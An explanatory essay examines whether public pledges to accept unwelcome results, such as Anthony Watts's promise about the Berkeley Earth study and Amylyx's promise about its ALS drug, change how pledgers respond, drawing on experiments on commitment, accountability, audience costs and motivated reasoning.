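# Do public pledges to accept unwelcome evaluation results change how people and organisations respond to them?

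## What is a pledge to accept unwelcome results, and how could we tell whether it works?

An acceptance pledge is a promise that a person or organisation makes, before knowing a result, to accept it or act on it even if it is unwelcome. Commentators have made such pledges about scientific studies, and drug companies have made them about clinical trials. AI developers publish similar policies that specify which test results would oblige them to add safeguards or stop.

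In March 2011 Anthony Watts, a blogger sceptical of the global temperature record, wrote that he was "prepared to accept whatever result" a new study of the data produced, even if it proved him wrong. The study, by the Berkeley Earth project, confirmed the warming that year. A critic's blog post, *The BEST Kind of Skepticism* (dana1981, 2011), records that Watts then called the project's paper "fatally flawed".

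In September 2022 the drug company Amylyx made a pledge about its new drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease. According to Pink Sheet's *Amylyx's Relyvrio Withdrawal May Trigger More Public Pledges*, the company told advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it would do what was right for patients if the drug failed a larger trial, including taking it off the market. The trial failed, and about a month later Amylyx (2024) announced that it was withdrawing the drug.

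Watts broke his promise and Amylyx kept its own, but neither case shows whether the promise made a difference. Watts might have attacked the study just as hard if he had promised nothing. Amylyx's drug had just failed a large trial, so the company might have withdrawn it even without a promise.

### The parts of a pledge

Anyone who wants to check a pledge later should look for five things in it. The trigger is the result that obliges the pledger to respond, and the judge decides whether it has occurred. The promised response is what the pledger will then do. The audience is the people who hear the promise and can hold the pledger to it. An escape clause, if there is one, sets out when the pledger need not keep the promise.

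Amylyx's trigger was clear because the company named a particular trial, and a trial of that kind has a primary endpoint, the measure its designers have agreed will determine whether it succeeded. The gap between drug and placebo was so small that chance alone would produce one at least as large about two times in three, going by the figures in BioSpace's *Amylyx Sheds More Light on Relyvrio’s Late-Stage Trial Failure in ALS* (2024). That left very little doubt about whether the trigger had been met. The promised response was looser, because the company could have interpreted "what is right for patients" for itself. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a medical ethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Pink Sheet that remarks of this sort leave "too many loose ends for companies to wiggle out of later", even as they may sway the advisers' votes.

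Watts pledged to accept any result, which sounds stricter, but he didn't name anyone to judge the study, so he judged it himself when the result came.

There is a good case for escape clauses, though they look like bad faith and sometimes are. In *Commitment Contracts*, Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009) imagine a runner who signs a contract to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks during a ten-mile training session. Whether she was wise to sign depends on whether she is better informed before the run or during it. Beforehand she may have forgotten how much running hurts, which she knows exactly once she is on the road. Similarly, someone who pledges to accept a result has no unwelcome number to explain away before the test, but may learn afterwards that half the instruments broke. An escape clause that lists such faults in advance lets them use that knowledge without reopening the rest of the pledge.

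### Believing, publishing and acting

"Accepting" a result can mean at least three things, and people who make or report pledges often don't distinguish between them. The pledger may be promising to believe the result, to publish it, or to act on it, for example when deciding whether to keep selling a drug.

A pledger can keep one of these and break another. Amylyx published its trial and acted on it, but BioSpace reported that after the withdrawal its co-chief executive, Joshua Cohen, was still wondering aloud whether the failure was "just statistical chance". The company did what it had promised without having settled what it believed. A scientist could do the reverse, privately accepting that a favourite hypothesis is wrong but leaving the data unpublished.

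The three promises also differ in how well an outsider can check them. Anyone can see whether a product has been withdrawn from the market, but people can notice a missing publication only if they knew the study was under way. Beliefs are the hardest to check, because outsiders can observe only what people say they think or how they behave when something depends on it. Decisions also rarely follow from belief alone. A company might fully accept that its trial failed and still argue for keeping the drug on sale because patients have no other treatment.

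### Public or private, bare or backed

People also make such commitments in private. A researcher may write down, for themselves alone, what would change their mind. Someone answering a survey may tell the researchers how they would respond to a fact, without their answer being made public. These commitments can still influence the person who makes them, through memory or a wish to be consistent, but they don't put the person's reputation at stake. Most of the experiments relevant to acceptance pledges use private commitments, so applying their results to public pledges involves some guesswork.

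A separate question is what the pledger loses by breaking the promise. Bryan and colleagues place commitments on a spectrum from soft to hard. At the soft end the only cost is psychological, as with a savings account that its owner has labelled "Hawaiian Vacation". A harder version is an account that forfeits its interest if the saver misses a monthly payment. Soft commitments have a poor reputation, and New Year's resolutions show why: in one study that they cite, of 3,000 people who made resolutions, 52% were confident of success and 12% managed it. (They call the evidence on resolutions light.)

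Their definition of a commitment device excludes arrangements made strategically, to influence someone else. A scientist who wants protection from their own bias fits the definition well, but Amylyx does not, because its pledge helped to persuade some of the FDA's advisers to support approval before the larger trial had finished. Findings about people who use commitment devices may therefore have little bearing on organisations that offer a pledge in exchange for something.

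Amylyx's promise also had no legal force. For some other drugs, which receive what the FDA calls accelerated approval, the law lets the agency require a further trial and use a faster procedure to withdraw the drug if that trial fails. Even so, Pink Sheet counted three cases in which companies contested such withdrawals, and the disputes lasted months or years.

### How far should a belief move?

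We can judge a promise to act by checking whether the pledger did what they promised. To judge a promise to believe a result, we need to know how much the evidence should have changed the pledger's mind. The usual standard is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability that combines how likely a claim seemed beforehand with how well it predicted what then happened.

Suppose an expert is 70% sure of a theory. The expert says that a certain event has a probability of 0.2 if the theory is true and 0.8 if it is false, and then the event happens. Imagine 100 situations like this one. In 70 of them the theory is true, and the event occurs in 14 of those (70 × 0.2). In the other 30 the theory is false, and the event occurs in 24 (30 × 0.8). The event therefore occurs in 38 situations, and the theory is true in 14 of them:

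P(theory | event) = (0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.14 / 0.38 ≈ 0.37

The expert's belief should fall from 70% to about 37%. An expert who stays at 65% has moved in the right direction but much too little. Critics who demand that the expert renounce the theory are asking for more than the evidence supports, because at 37% it could still be true. The inputs are all the expert's own, so the calculation tests whether the expert is consistent, not whether 0.2 and 0.8 were sensible numbers.

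Bayes' rule can also justify discounting a result. If the same expert had thought beforehand that there was an even chance the report was worthless, meaning equally likely to appear whether the theory was true or false, the two probabilities would move closer together, to 0.35 and 0.65. Belief should then fall only to about 56%. Lilley and Wheaton (2024), in *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, explain why this makes it so difficult to prove motivated reasoning, the habit of judging evidence more harshly when its conclusion is unwelcome. Unwelcome information also tends to be surprising, and it is reasonable to doubt a fallible source more when its report is more surprising. Someone whose belief barely changes after reading an unwelcome finding may be biased, or may just distrust the source.

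Their way around this is to ask people in advance what they would believe if they learned a particular fact. The answer reflects any distrust the person already feels, so it provides a personal standard for how far their beliefs should move. The question must name the source, because people may answer differently if asked to suppose that a claim is true than if asked to suppose that NASA reported it. Pledges need to be specific for the same reason. Almost anyone will promise to accept the truth, but a promise is demanding only if it binds the pledger to accept the result of a specific test.

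### What the evidence can show

The most direct evidence compares what people said they would do with what they did. If they stated the pledge precisely enough, this comparison shows whether they kept it, and if they stated probabilities, it also shows how far short they fell. It cannot show whether the pledge had any effect, because nobody can observe how the same person would have responded to the same result without pledging.

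Comparing people who pledged with people who did not can mislead, because pledgers choose to pledge and may already differ from everyone else. This selection problem can make pledges look either more or less effective than they are.

Some people pledge because they expect to win. Watts had long argued that badly placed weather stations skewed the temperature record, and he had helped the Berkeley team select stations for its study, as Carbon Brief's *Sceptics make BEST U-turn as study indicates warming* (2011) reported. He may well have thought a promise to accept the result carried no risk. If many pledgers are like that, they will include a lot of confident people who take defeat badly, and pledging will look useless or even harmful. Only an unwelcome result tests the promise, so confident pledgers who turn out to be right provide no evidence about whether pledging works.

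Some people pledge because they are already open to correction, which makes pledging look more effective than it is. Suppose half of 100 companies are open-minded and drop a failed product 80% of the time, while the other half are stubborn and do so 20% of the time, and pledging changes neither rate. If 40 of the open-minded companies pledge but only 10 of the stubborn ones do, 68% of pledgers will drop a failed product, compared with 32% of the rest, a gap of 36 percentage points that the pledge did not cause.

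Studies of American teenagers who pledge to abstain from sex until marriage have faced this problem. Two studies used regression and found that the pledges delayed sex. Rosenbaum (2009), in *Patient teenagers?*, objected that regression cannot correct for large differences that existed before anyone pledged. She instead compared pledgers with non-pledgers who closely resembled them, and found that their sexual behaviour did not differ, though pledgers were less likely to use birth control. This is a better comparison, but matching can only balance the characteristics that a survey records. The leader of a similar study, writing in RAND's *Virginity Pledges Work for Some Teens* (2009), noted that its findings appeared to conflict directly with Rosenbaum's.

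Political scientists have had the same dispute about treaties. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) asked whether states comply because they signed or because of the conditions that led them to sign. The test case was an article of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement under which states promise not to restrict their current accounts, which cover payments for trade. Beth Simmons had estimated that signing made a state up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. Von Stein tried to allow for selection, meaning the conditions that led states to sign, and estimated 13 points. In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied that most of the gap came from other modelling choices, such as how to handle the passage of time. With those choices held fixed, allowing for selection cut one of the larger estimates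 only from about 16 points to 13.

They also argued that a commitment can both screen and constrain. Because ratifying a treaty is burdensome, a government will usually do it only if it expects to comply, and once it has ratified, it has more reputation to lose by backing out. That seems right, and it applies to acceptance pledges too: a group of pledgers can be unusually open to correction and still behave better for having pledged. But the estimated effect in this exchange depended to an uncomfortable degree on the model, even with data on whole countries over many years, and the evidence about bloggers and drug companies is far thinner.

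Random assignment removes the selection problem, because the people who commit in advance and those who don't should then be alike on average in everything else, including openness to correction. For instance, Ebersole (2019), in *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs*, had some participants report predictions about their performance on an anagram task before attempting it and others report them only afterwards. Lilley and Wheaton ran a larger experiment with 2,000 participants and nine political issues. For each issue, they randomly assigned each respondent to one of three groups. The first group gave an opinion, and the second gave one after learning a relevant fact. The third said what they would think if the fact were true, then learned that it was true and gave an opinion again. This design compares how far people say they would move with how far others actually move on learning the same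 fact, and tests whether people who have committed to an answer stick to it.

The drawback is that the setting is less realistic. These participants had no product to sell and no followers to disappoint, and they committed themselves because a researcher asked them to. A regulator could hardly choose at random which companies must promise to withdraw a failed drug. An experiment of this kind also averages over everyone who takes part, including people who would never have volunteered a pledge and who may respond differently from those who would. When Simmons and Hopkins reran von Stein's model, the treaty's estimated effect was 14 percentage points for the average state that had signed and 10 for the average state that had not, with a wide overlap in the margins of error. A regulator who wants to demand pledges from every company needs to know the effect on the reluctant ones, which studies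 of volunteers cannot measure.

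## Why might a public pledge help, and why might it backfire?

People often keep promises that nobody could punish them for breaking. Corazzini, Kube and colleagues ran laboratory elections and found that candidates' campaign promises influenced how the winners later behaved. They argue that people dislike breaking their word in itself, so a promise can affect behaviour even when the candidate has no reputation to protect.

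In a randomised experiment in the Philippines, where candidates often buy votes, Hicken, Leider and colleagues (2017) invited voters to promise not to sell theirs. Most agreed, and in the election with the lowest stakes the invitation reduced vote-selling by 10.9 percentage points. The effect was smaller in races where buyers paid more. A softer promise, to vote according to conscience even after taking the money, was significantly less effective.

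The same wish to keep one's word might help someone tempted to ignore an unwelcome result. But a voter knows whether they have sold their vote, whereas someone who promised to accept a fair test can decide afterwards that the test wasn't fair.

### Committing to a position or to a procedure

The wish to be consistent can also make people harder to persuade. Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, asked 101 students to pick which of three lines matched a fourth. In one version, each student sat behind a partition and watched a panel of lights that supposedly showed three other people's answers. The experimenters controlled the lights, and on 24 of the 36 trials they showed the same wrong answer for all three.

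Students who kept no record of their own first judgement went along with the others' wrong answers 5.92 times on average. The average was 3.90 for those who first wrote their answer on an erasable pad that nobody else would see, and 1.38 for those who wrote it on a signed sheet for the experimenter. Another group, who wrote on unsigned sheets that they later threw away, resisted just as well as the signers. Deutsch and Gerard guessed that writing something indelible felt public even when it wasn't. Each group had only 11 to 13 students, so the exact averages are uncertain, but the drop from almost six errors to fewer than two is large.

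Stubbornness helped here because the lines were easy to judge and the students' first answers were usually right. If the others had been right, the same commitment would presumably have kept the students from correcting their mistakes.

So it matters whether a pledger commits to a conclusion or to a procedure. A company that has announced that its drug works can stay consistent only by defending the drug. If it has instead promised to withdraw the drug should a trial miss its primary endpoint, it can change course and still keep its word. This is an inference from Deutsch and Gerard's results, because they didn't test commitments to a procedure.

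Many pledgers have announced both a position and a promise to accept the result. Watts had already taken a side in public when he promised to accept the Berkeley result, and once it came he could not keep both his position and his promise. Pledgers could leave out predictions, but then nobody could work out how far their beliefs should move. Stating a probability may be a reasonable compromise, since someone who said 70% has less to defend than someone who claimed certainty.

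### Having to explain oneself

A public pledge also makes the pledger aware that others will expect an explanation later. Psychologists call this accountability. The standard review, *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), examines when accountability reduces biases, when it has no effect and when it makes them worse. Philip Tetlock later told the journalist Julie Beck (2017) that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted forms of accountability" make people more self-critical.

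Timing seems to matter. An experiment that Tetlock and two colleagues published in 1989 suggests that people think about a contested issue in simpler terms when they must justify a view they have already committed to. The audience matters too. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of advertising agency staff in a simulated meeting, found that accountable managers sometimes emphasised what was acceptable to the people they answered to over the most accurate information. A pledger who answers mainly to followers or shareholders may be tempted to do the same.

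The most worrying evidence comes from *Motivated reasoning and policy information* (Christensen and Moynihan, 2020). The researchers showed Danish city councillors and members of the public a table of satisfaction figures for two providers of elderly care, one municipal and one private, and asked which had performed better. The correct answer was the provider with 83.0% of users satisfied, compared with 74.7% for the other, but respondents had to work out the percentages themselves. Some respondents were told beforehand that they would have to write an argument for their answer, suitable for discussion with someone who disagreed.

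The table gives the estimated chance of a correct answer for people with the strongest views on public and private services, depending on whether the figures supported those views.

| Group | Welcome figures | Unwelcome figures | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians, no argument required | 92% | 57% | 35 |
| Politicians, argument required | 98% | 44% | 54 |
| Public, no argument required | 83% | 32% | 51 |
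| Public, argument required | 81% | 47% | 34 |

Having to justify themselves made the politicians more biased. It seemed to make the public less biased, but that result is weak (p = 0.09) and loses significance entirely when the analysis includes people who failed an attention check.

The politicians did put in effort. In a separate experiment about schools, those who had to write an argument spent 21% longer looking at the information. Christensen and Moynihan suspect that politicians learn on the job to use such effort to defend their positions. In their data, the effect appeared among experienced councillors but not among those elected the year before, although the estimates are too imprecise to show that the two groups differ. The written arguments also fit this explanation, as experienced councillors tended to cite the satisfaction figures when these supported their position and to bring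 up other considerations, such as fairness, when they didn't.

People who make acceptance pledges are often more like the experienced councillors than the public, because their work includes defending a position. But the councillors had not agreed beforehand what the figures would have to show, and they were instructed to persuade an opponent. A company writing a press release after a failed trial is in a similar position, unless its pledge already specifies what it must do.

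### Agreeing to a test and then explaining it away

Settling the test in advance doesn't always help. In a lecture, *Adversarial Collaboration*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described how he and his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, had tried to resolve a disagreement by experiment about forty years earlier. They were studying a visual effect involving apparent motion and disagreed about the role of attention in it. One February an invitation arrived to a conference that November, and Kahneman proposed that they give back-to-back talks. Treisman objected that they didn't agree. He replied that they had plenty of time to run experiments and find out who was right.

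Kahneman would design a study whose predicted result he thought Treisman could not explain, and get her to agree beforehand that this result would contradict her theory. The study would come out as he had predicted, and within minutes she would find a plausible reason why the result was compatible with her view. Kahneman called this the "15 IQ point benefit", because she was always clever but became extraordinary at these moments. He would design another experiment, and the same thing would happen.

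Eventually Treisman lost patience and designed a critical test of Kahneman's theory, which he accepted as fair. The result was what she had expected, and he promptly found a reason to reject it. They gave their talks in November without resolving the disagreement and took another eight years to publish the work, and neither of them changed their mind.

Kahneman thinks people in this position go back on their word in good faith. Before an experiment, they reason forward from their theory to its predictions. If the test is serious, the theory can accommodate the result their opponent predicts only with some extra assumption, which is hard to think of in advance. It is easier to concede that the result would count against the theory, especially if they don't expect it. Once they know the result, they can reason backwards from it and find the missing assumption much more easily. They then think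 their only mistake was agreeing that the experiment would prove anything.

This is Kahneman's recollection, and he doesn't say what Treisman's explanations were, so we can't judge them. An explanation found after the fact may also be correct. Kahneman had once claimed that people kick themselves more over things they did than over things they failed to do. Two colleagues then found that old people spend more time regretting what they had not done. Kahneman replied that this kind of regret is wistful and not very intense, and he counted that reply as another use of his 15 points. When the three of them tested this together, such regret turned out to be mostly wistful but sometimes intense, so his excuse was partly right. Kahneman's later protocol for studies between opponents allows for this by having both sides accept beforehand that the first experiment will be inconclusive.

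A pledge to do something specific is harder to escape by deciding afterwards that the test was a bad one. Treisman could decide that an experiment had never tested her theory, but a company that promised to withdraw a drug if a trial failed has still made that promise, whatever it now thinks of the trial.

### What it costs to admit being wrong

People might also refuse to accept a result because they fear looking foolish. Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015), in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, asked 281 published scientists to imagine that another laboratory had failed to reproduce a finding. For some the finding was their own, and for others it was a colleague's. The original scientist then responded online, either admitting that they seemed to have been wrong or insisting that the effect was real. Participants rated the damage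 to that scientist's reputation on a scale from 1 to 5.

Scientists who imagined their own finding expected more damage (2.87) than scientists judging a colleague said they would cause (2.24). Fetterman and Sassenberg conclude that scientists overestimate the harm. Some of the gap may come from people flattering themselves, because those judging a colleague reported their own reactions, while the others predicted how everybody else would react.

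A colleague who admitted the error got a lower average damage rating (2.09) than one who refused (2.38). Scientists imagining their own case expected almost no difference (2.85 if they admitted the error and 2.90 if they refused). The one exception was suspicion of their other work, which they tended to expect would rise if they admitted the error. Those judging a colleague were, if anything, more suspicious after a refusal.

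On most measures, the scientists did not expect admitting they were wrong to hurt them, and Fetterman and Sassenberg find it curious that scientists don't do it more often. Kahneman's account suggests this is because, by the time scientists respond, they no longer think they were wrong.

Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016), in *Scientists’ Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, found a similar pattern among 4,786 American adults. Respondents rated an unnamed researcher who had published an interesting result, then rated the researcher again under different accounts of what happened next. Ratings of the researcher's ethics rose by 0.44 standard deviations when the researcher tried to repeat the study, failed and published the failure, compared with 0.28 when someone else successfully repeated it. Ratings fell by 0.29 when the researcher dismissed the failure. A sample of 313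 psychology researchers gave broadly similar answers.

But the same researchers thought that a scientist with exciting but uncertain results was more likely to get and keep a job than one with boring but certain results, so colleagues may admire an honest admission without rewarding it. Respondents in both studies knew almost nothing about the scientists they were judging, and none of those scientists had made a pledge. A drug company that accepts a bad result mainly loses sales, and public goodwill may not make up for that.

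### Will anyone punish a broken pledge?

A public pledge adds a possible penalty for breaking one's word. Political scientists call such penalties audience costs and have studied them mostly in connection with threats of war. In the model in Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), a leader who backs down in an international crisis faces a penalty at home, which grows as the public confrontation continues. By risking this penalty, a leader shows the adversary that the threat is serious.

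Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, tested whether Americans punish inconsistency itself. They described a foreign invasion to about 2,200 people. In some versions the president threatened to send troops and then didn't, and in others he promised to stay out and then went in. The president lost support both ways, though more for the empty threat. But *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022), a replication, found no penalty for breaking the promise to stay out. The replication is less encouraging for acceptance pledges, because they are promises rather than threats.

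Excuses also reduce the penalty. When the president in Levy and colleagues' experiment cited new information, respondents punished both reversals less. In another experiment, *Is There a Trump Effect?* (2019), merely saying that backing down was "in America's interest" helped, and even Democrats accepted this from Donald Trump. Someone who wants to escape an acceptance pledge will almost always have new information to cite, because they can look for flaws in the study after seeing its result.

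The evidence from real crises is weaker still. In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders usually kept their threats vague enough that they could back down, and the public cared more about whether a policy was good than whether it matched the leader's earlier statements. A common objection is that leaders avoid threats they might have to abandon, so the largest penalties are never observed. Snyder and Borghard accept that leaders avoid reckless bluffs, but think they do so mainly because bluffing is bad policy.

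If audiences for acceptance pledges behave the same way, a pledger's supporters will rarely enforce the promise. Watts's readers probably cared more about the temperature record than about whether he kept his word, and a critic documented his reversal.

### A simple model

The following model is only an illustration. Suppose that a pledger cares about nothing but costs. Let *p* be the chance that a breach would be plain to other people, *L* the reputational loss if it is, and *C* the cost of complying. The pledger keeps the pledge if:

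p × L > C

Suppose a pledger would lose 100 units by complying, and would lose 150 with probability *p* by breaking the pledge. If the trigger is vague and *p* is 0.5, the expected loss from breaking the pledge is 75, so the pledger is better off breaking it. A clear trigger that raises *p* to 0.9 makes the expected loss 135, and complying is then better. The two options are equal when *p* is two-thirds.

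An excuse that people accept lowers *L*. If it halves the loss to 75, the expected loss is only 67.5, and the pledger will break the clear pledge too. Raising *C* also makes a pledger more likely to break a pledge, which fits the Philippine experiment, where the promise worked less well when buyers offered more for a vote.

Pledgers may also keep a pledge when they would have done the same thing without it. Suppose a company would lose 120 of the 150 for ignoring a failed trial and the other 30 for breaking its promise. With a clear trigger, it would expect to lose 108 even without a pledge, which is more than the 100 that complying would cost. The pledge changes the decision only if complying costs between 108 and 135. Amylyx's pledge may have made no difference to its decision, since its trial failed so clearly.

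If the model is right, pledgers will also prefer vague triggers if they can still benefit from pledging. Voters may strengthen that preference, because *Asymmetric Accountability* found in survey experiments that governments often lose more support for breaking election pledges than they gain for keeping them. One way to avoid vague triggers is to have someone else write the pledge. For example, American politicians who sign the anti-tax pledge promoted by the activist Grover Norquist, which The American Prospect (2012) described as the best-known political pledge, don't choose its wording.

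Larger penalties do less to stop people from breaking a pledge in good faith than from breaking it deliberately. Someone who believes the trigger was never met doesn't think they are breaking the pledge, and probably expects others to agree. To hold that person to the pledge, someone else has to decide whether the trigger was met.

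## What happens in experiments when people say in advance how they would respond to evidence?

An outside judge would matter less if people held themselves to what they had said. Lilley and Wheaton tested whether people do this by asking them how a fact would change their opinions and later telling them the fact was true.

Their 2,000 respondents were a nationally representative sample of Americans from the survey company Prolific, and each answered questions on five of the nine issues, picked at random. Most of the issues, such as gun control, affirmative action and taxes on the richest 1%, divide Americans by party, though one was about the Olympics.

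The crime issue shows how the survey worked. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Closely Held Political Beliefs Often Immune to Conflicting Information*, respondents guessed the 2020 murder rate in Jacksonville and Fort Worth, the two largest cities with Republican mayors. For comparison, they saw the FBI's figure of 6.7 murders per 100,000 people for New York and Los Angeles, the two largest with Democratic mayors. The FBI's figure for the Republican cities was 13.5, about twice as high. Respondents then answered two opinion questions, one on whether Democratic mayors' policies lead to more crime and one on whether criminal justice should put rehabilitation before punishment.

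The control group answered without learning the figure for the Republican cities, and the information group learned it first. The hypothetical group saw three possible figures, each on its own page, and for one of the two opinion questions said what they would think if the FBI had reported that number. One of the three, 13.5, was the true figure, but respondents didn't know which. At the end of the survey, the hypothetical group learned the true figure and gave their actual opinion on both questions. A week later, Lilley and Wheaton asked people for their opinions again.

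To combine the issues, the researchers scored every answer from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning that the opinion had moved in the direction the fact supported. That direction can depend on what a person had guessed. For example, according to NASA, 19 of the previous 20 years were among the hottest on record. Most people had guessed fewer, so the fact should have made them more worried, but it was slightly good news for the few who had guessed 20. Lilley and Wheaton therefore ran the analysis twice, once using the same direction for everyone on an issue and once basing the direction on each person's guess, and the main results were similar.

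People in the hypothetical group said the facts would change their opinions, and their answers differed clearly from the control group's. The information group learned the same facts and answered almost exactly as the control group did. Brian Wheaton told UCLA Anderson Review that people say they will change their views a lot, "but then they actually don't do that at all."

The gap was statistically significant on five of the nine issues. Each issue had only about 1,100 respondents split among three groups, so the result for any single issue is noisy. But if there were no real gap on any issue, chance would usually produce at most one significant result.

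### Is the gap a sign of bias?

Lilley and Wheaton explain the gap with an economic model in which people care both about being right and about holding beliefs that suit the group they identify with. In this model, departing a little from the evidence makes people's beliefs only very slightly less accurate but noticeably more comfortable.

Suppose the evidence supports a belief of 4 on the five-point scale, but someone would be happiest believing 2. As an illustration, let the cost of holding belief *b* be the sum of two squared distances:

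cost = (b − 4)² + (b − 2)²

A belief of 4 is perfectly accurate but produces a discomfort of 4. Moving to 3.9 adds only 0.01 for inaccuracy and cuts the discomfort to 3.61. The sum of the two is lowest at 3, halfway between the evidence and the belief the person would prefer.

Lilley and Wheaton suspect that people also like to see themselves as open-minded. A hypothetical question lets them do that without giving anything up yet. Jettinghoff (2025) similarly reports in *Believe What You Will* that people who say they value being unbiased still reason in a biased way when they have a moral stake in the answer. If so, a general declaration of open-mindedness does little to predict how someone will treat a particular unwelcome result.

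The main evidence that the gap reflects motivated reasoning is that it was larger for unwelcome facts. Lilley and Wheaton counted a fact as unwelcome to one side if it was closer to what the other side had guessed. Democrats and Republicans both overestimated the share of people killed by police who were black (26.4%, according to the Washington Post's database), but Democrats overestimated it by more, so the true figure counted as unwelcome to them. The NASA figure counted as unwelcome to Republicans, whose error was larger.

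Another possible explanation is that people overestimate how much any fact would affect them. Seeing three different murder rates in a row may also prompt someone to give three different answers, even if no single figure would have mattered much to them. Lilley and Wheaton put the figures on separate pages to make the question look more like the one the information group answered, which probably reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

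The difference between welcome and unwelcome facts doesn't fully rule this out, because unwelcome facts were also further from what people had guessed, and people would presumably expect a more surprising fact to change their opinion more. Suppose they say a welcome fact would move them by 0.4 points and an unwelcome one by 0.8, but in each case they move only half as far as they said. The gap between the predicted and actual change is then 0.2 for the welcome fact and 0.4 for the unwelcome one, although they treated both the same way. Some of what Lilley and Wheaton measured could be this kind of error.

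Other researchers have found less political bias. In *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, Little and Nunnari (2025) randomly varied which party's endorsements of ballot propositions people saw and when they saw them. Under Bayes' rule, the order in which evidence arrives does not affect the final belief, but order will matter if learning who supports a proposal changes how people treat later information. They concluded that motivated reasoning about politics is less common than many people believe.

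Outside politics, people can change their beliefs a fair amount in response to unwelcome evidence. McDiarmid (2021) showed 1,096 psychologists the results of large attempts to repeat published studies, and the psychologists moved their beliefs towards the new results, though not as far as they should have.

So Lilley and Wheaton's information group, which did not move at all, may be an extreme case. Their finding about the people who had already said how they would respond is more important for acceptance pledges.

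### Sticking to an earlier answer

When people in the hypothetical group learned the true fact at the end of the survey, they mostly stuck to what they had said. Little or no gap remained on the question they had answered in advance, but on the other question about the same issue, the gap was almost as large as for people who had made no commitment. In the crime example, saying in advance how the FBI's figure would affect one's view of Democratic mayors would barely reduce the gap on the rehabilitation question.

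The effect also faded within a week. By then, much of the gap had returned even on the question people had answered in advance, though it was still smaller than on the related question. The evidence that any of the effect lasted is fairly weak, because this difference was statistically significant under only one of the two scoring methods.

Wheaton's explanation is that answering in advance "ties their hands". Someone who has just said that a figure of 13.5 would change their mind will find it awkward to repeat their old opinion after learning that the figure is 13.5. No answer they give to the related question would contradict what they said.

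This means people may only have been repeating themselves. Lilley and Wheaton considered this possibility when they registered their plans, then for a smaller study, in August 2021. They wrote that if the exercise worked better on the question people had already answered than on the related one, that would suggest a demand effect, where participants give the answer they think the situation calls for, rather than a real reduction in bias. They expected the follow-up survey to help distinguish the two, because the pressure to be consistent should have weakened after a week.

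By that standard, most of the improvement looks like a demand effect. In the 2024 paper, Lilley and Wheaton describe the result more favourably, as a way of reducing bias that works only under narrow conditions. The part of the improvement that lasted the week supports their later interpretation, but the earlier one fits the overall pattern better.

How much this matters depends on what someone has pledged. Repeating an earlier answer without meaning it doesn't keep a promise to believe a result. But people who promised to act may be able to keep their promise without being convinced, as when a company withdraws a drug only to avoid embarrassment.

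The effect is narrow, which is a problem for both kinds of pledge. Suppose a company sells a drug for one disease and is developing it for a second. It promises to stop selling the drug for the first disease if a trial fails. The failed trial may be bad news for both uses, but Lilley and Wheaton's results suggest that the promise would do little to make the company reconsider the second use unless the promise mentioned it.

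The effect may fade less with public pledges than it did in the survey. Lilley and Wheaton point out that people have to remember what they said, and after a week some respondents had probably forgotten. Anyone can look up a published pledge and quote it back to the pledger. But respondents learned the true facts in the same sitting as the hypothetical questions, whereas Amylyx waited more than a year for its trial result. After a delay that long, reminding people of their own words might restore the original effect, or they might have found reasons why those words no longer applied.

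### Writing down a prediction

Committing in advance can also make people worse at using new evidence. In an experiment in Falk and Zimmermann's *Information Processing and Commitment* (2018), people who had to write down a first estimate before receiving more information ended up with substantially less accurate beliefs than people who did not. Falk and Zimmermann attribute this to a desire to be consistent, which is also the most likely reason Lilley and Wheaton's respondents stood by their answers.

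Ebersole's anagram experiments seem to show the opposite. Participants who reported their predictions only after trying to unscramble the words gave predictions closer to their actual performance. This is a typical sign of hindsight bias, the tendency to think, once we know an outcome, that we expected it all along. Participants who had committed to a prediction beforehand found larger errors in their predictions, so they changed their beliefs about their verbal ability more.

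Suppose someone expects to solve 12 anagrams and solves 7. If they wrote down their prediction beforehand, they can see that they were wrong by five and may conclude that they are worse with words than they thought. If nobody asks what they expected until afterwards, they may say about 8, and so see little error to learn from.

Ebersole ran further experiments to check this explanation. The larger gap between prediction and performance did seem to account for the effect. People misremembering how they had originally rated their verbal ability, which would distort the measured change in their ratings, didn't seem to account for it. The effect was strongest among people who directly tested their own predictions. How much people changed their minds was also related to how valid they thought the task was, so people who write down a prediction can still dismiss the test.

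The two sets of findings are compatible, because people committed to different things. Falk and Zimmermann's participants wrote down an estimate of what the new information was about, so they could stay consistent only by neglecting that information. Ebersole's participants predicted a score. Once they knew the score, they couldn't defend the prediction, but they could still revise their opinion of their own ability. This supports the earlier inference from Deutsch and Gerard's experiment that pledgers should avoid committing to a conclusion. Forecasting a test's result is safer, provided the pledger doesn't treat the forecast as a position to defend.

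Some participants may have changed their minds too much, since a single anagram task is fairly weak evidence about verbal ability. It is also unclear how far the findings apply to scientists predicting their own results. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* quotes a 2026 paper in which Hartmut Blank and colleagues complain that people have taken for granted that researchers show hindsight bias about their own predictions.

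### Judging a study before seeing its result

People can commit in advance to an opinion of the test, rather than to what a result would make them think. In Ebersole's last experiment, some participants evaluated new scientific studies before learning the results. These participants' prior beliefs no longer had any relationship with how they rated the evidence, and they changed their beliefs more in response to it.

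*Of preferences and priors* reports four similar studies of political partisans, with 4,010 participants in total. Some participants rated the quality of a politically relevant study before they knew whether its result suited their side, and others rated it afterwards. The first group couldn't judge the study by its result, so their ratings served as a benchmark. The second group's ratings were biased by both what they wanted to be true and what they already believed.

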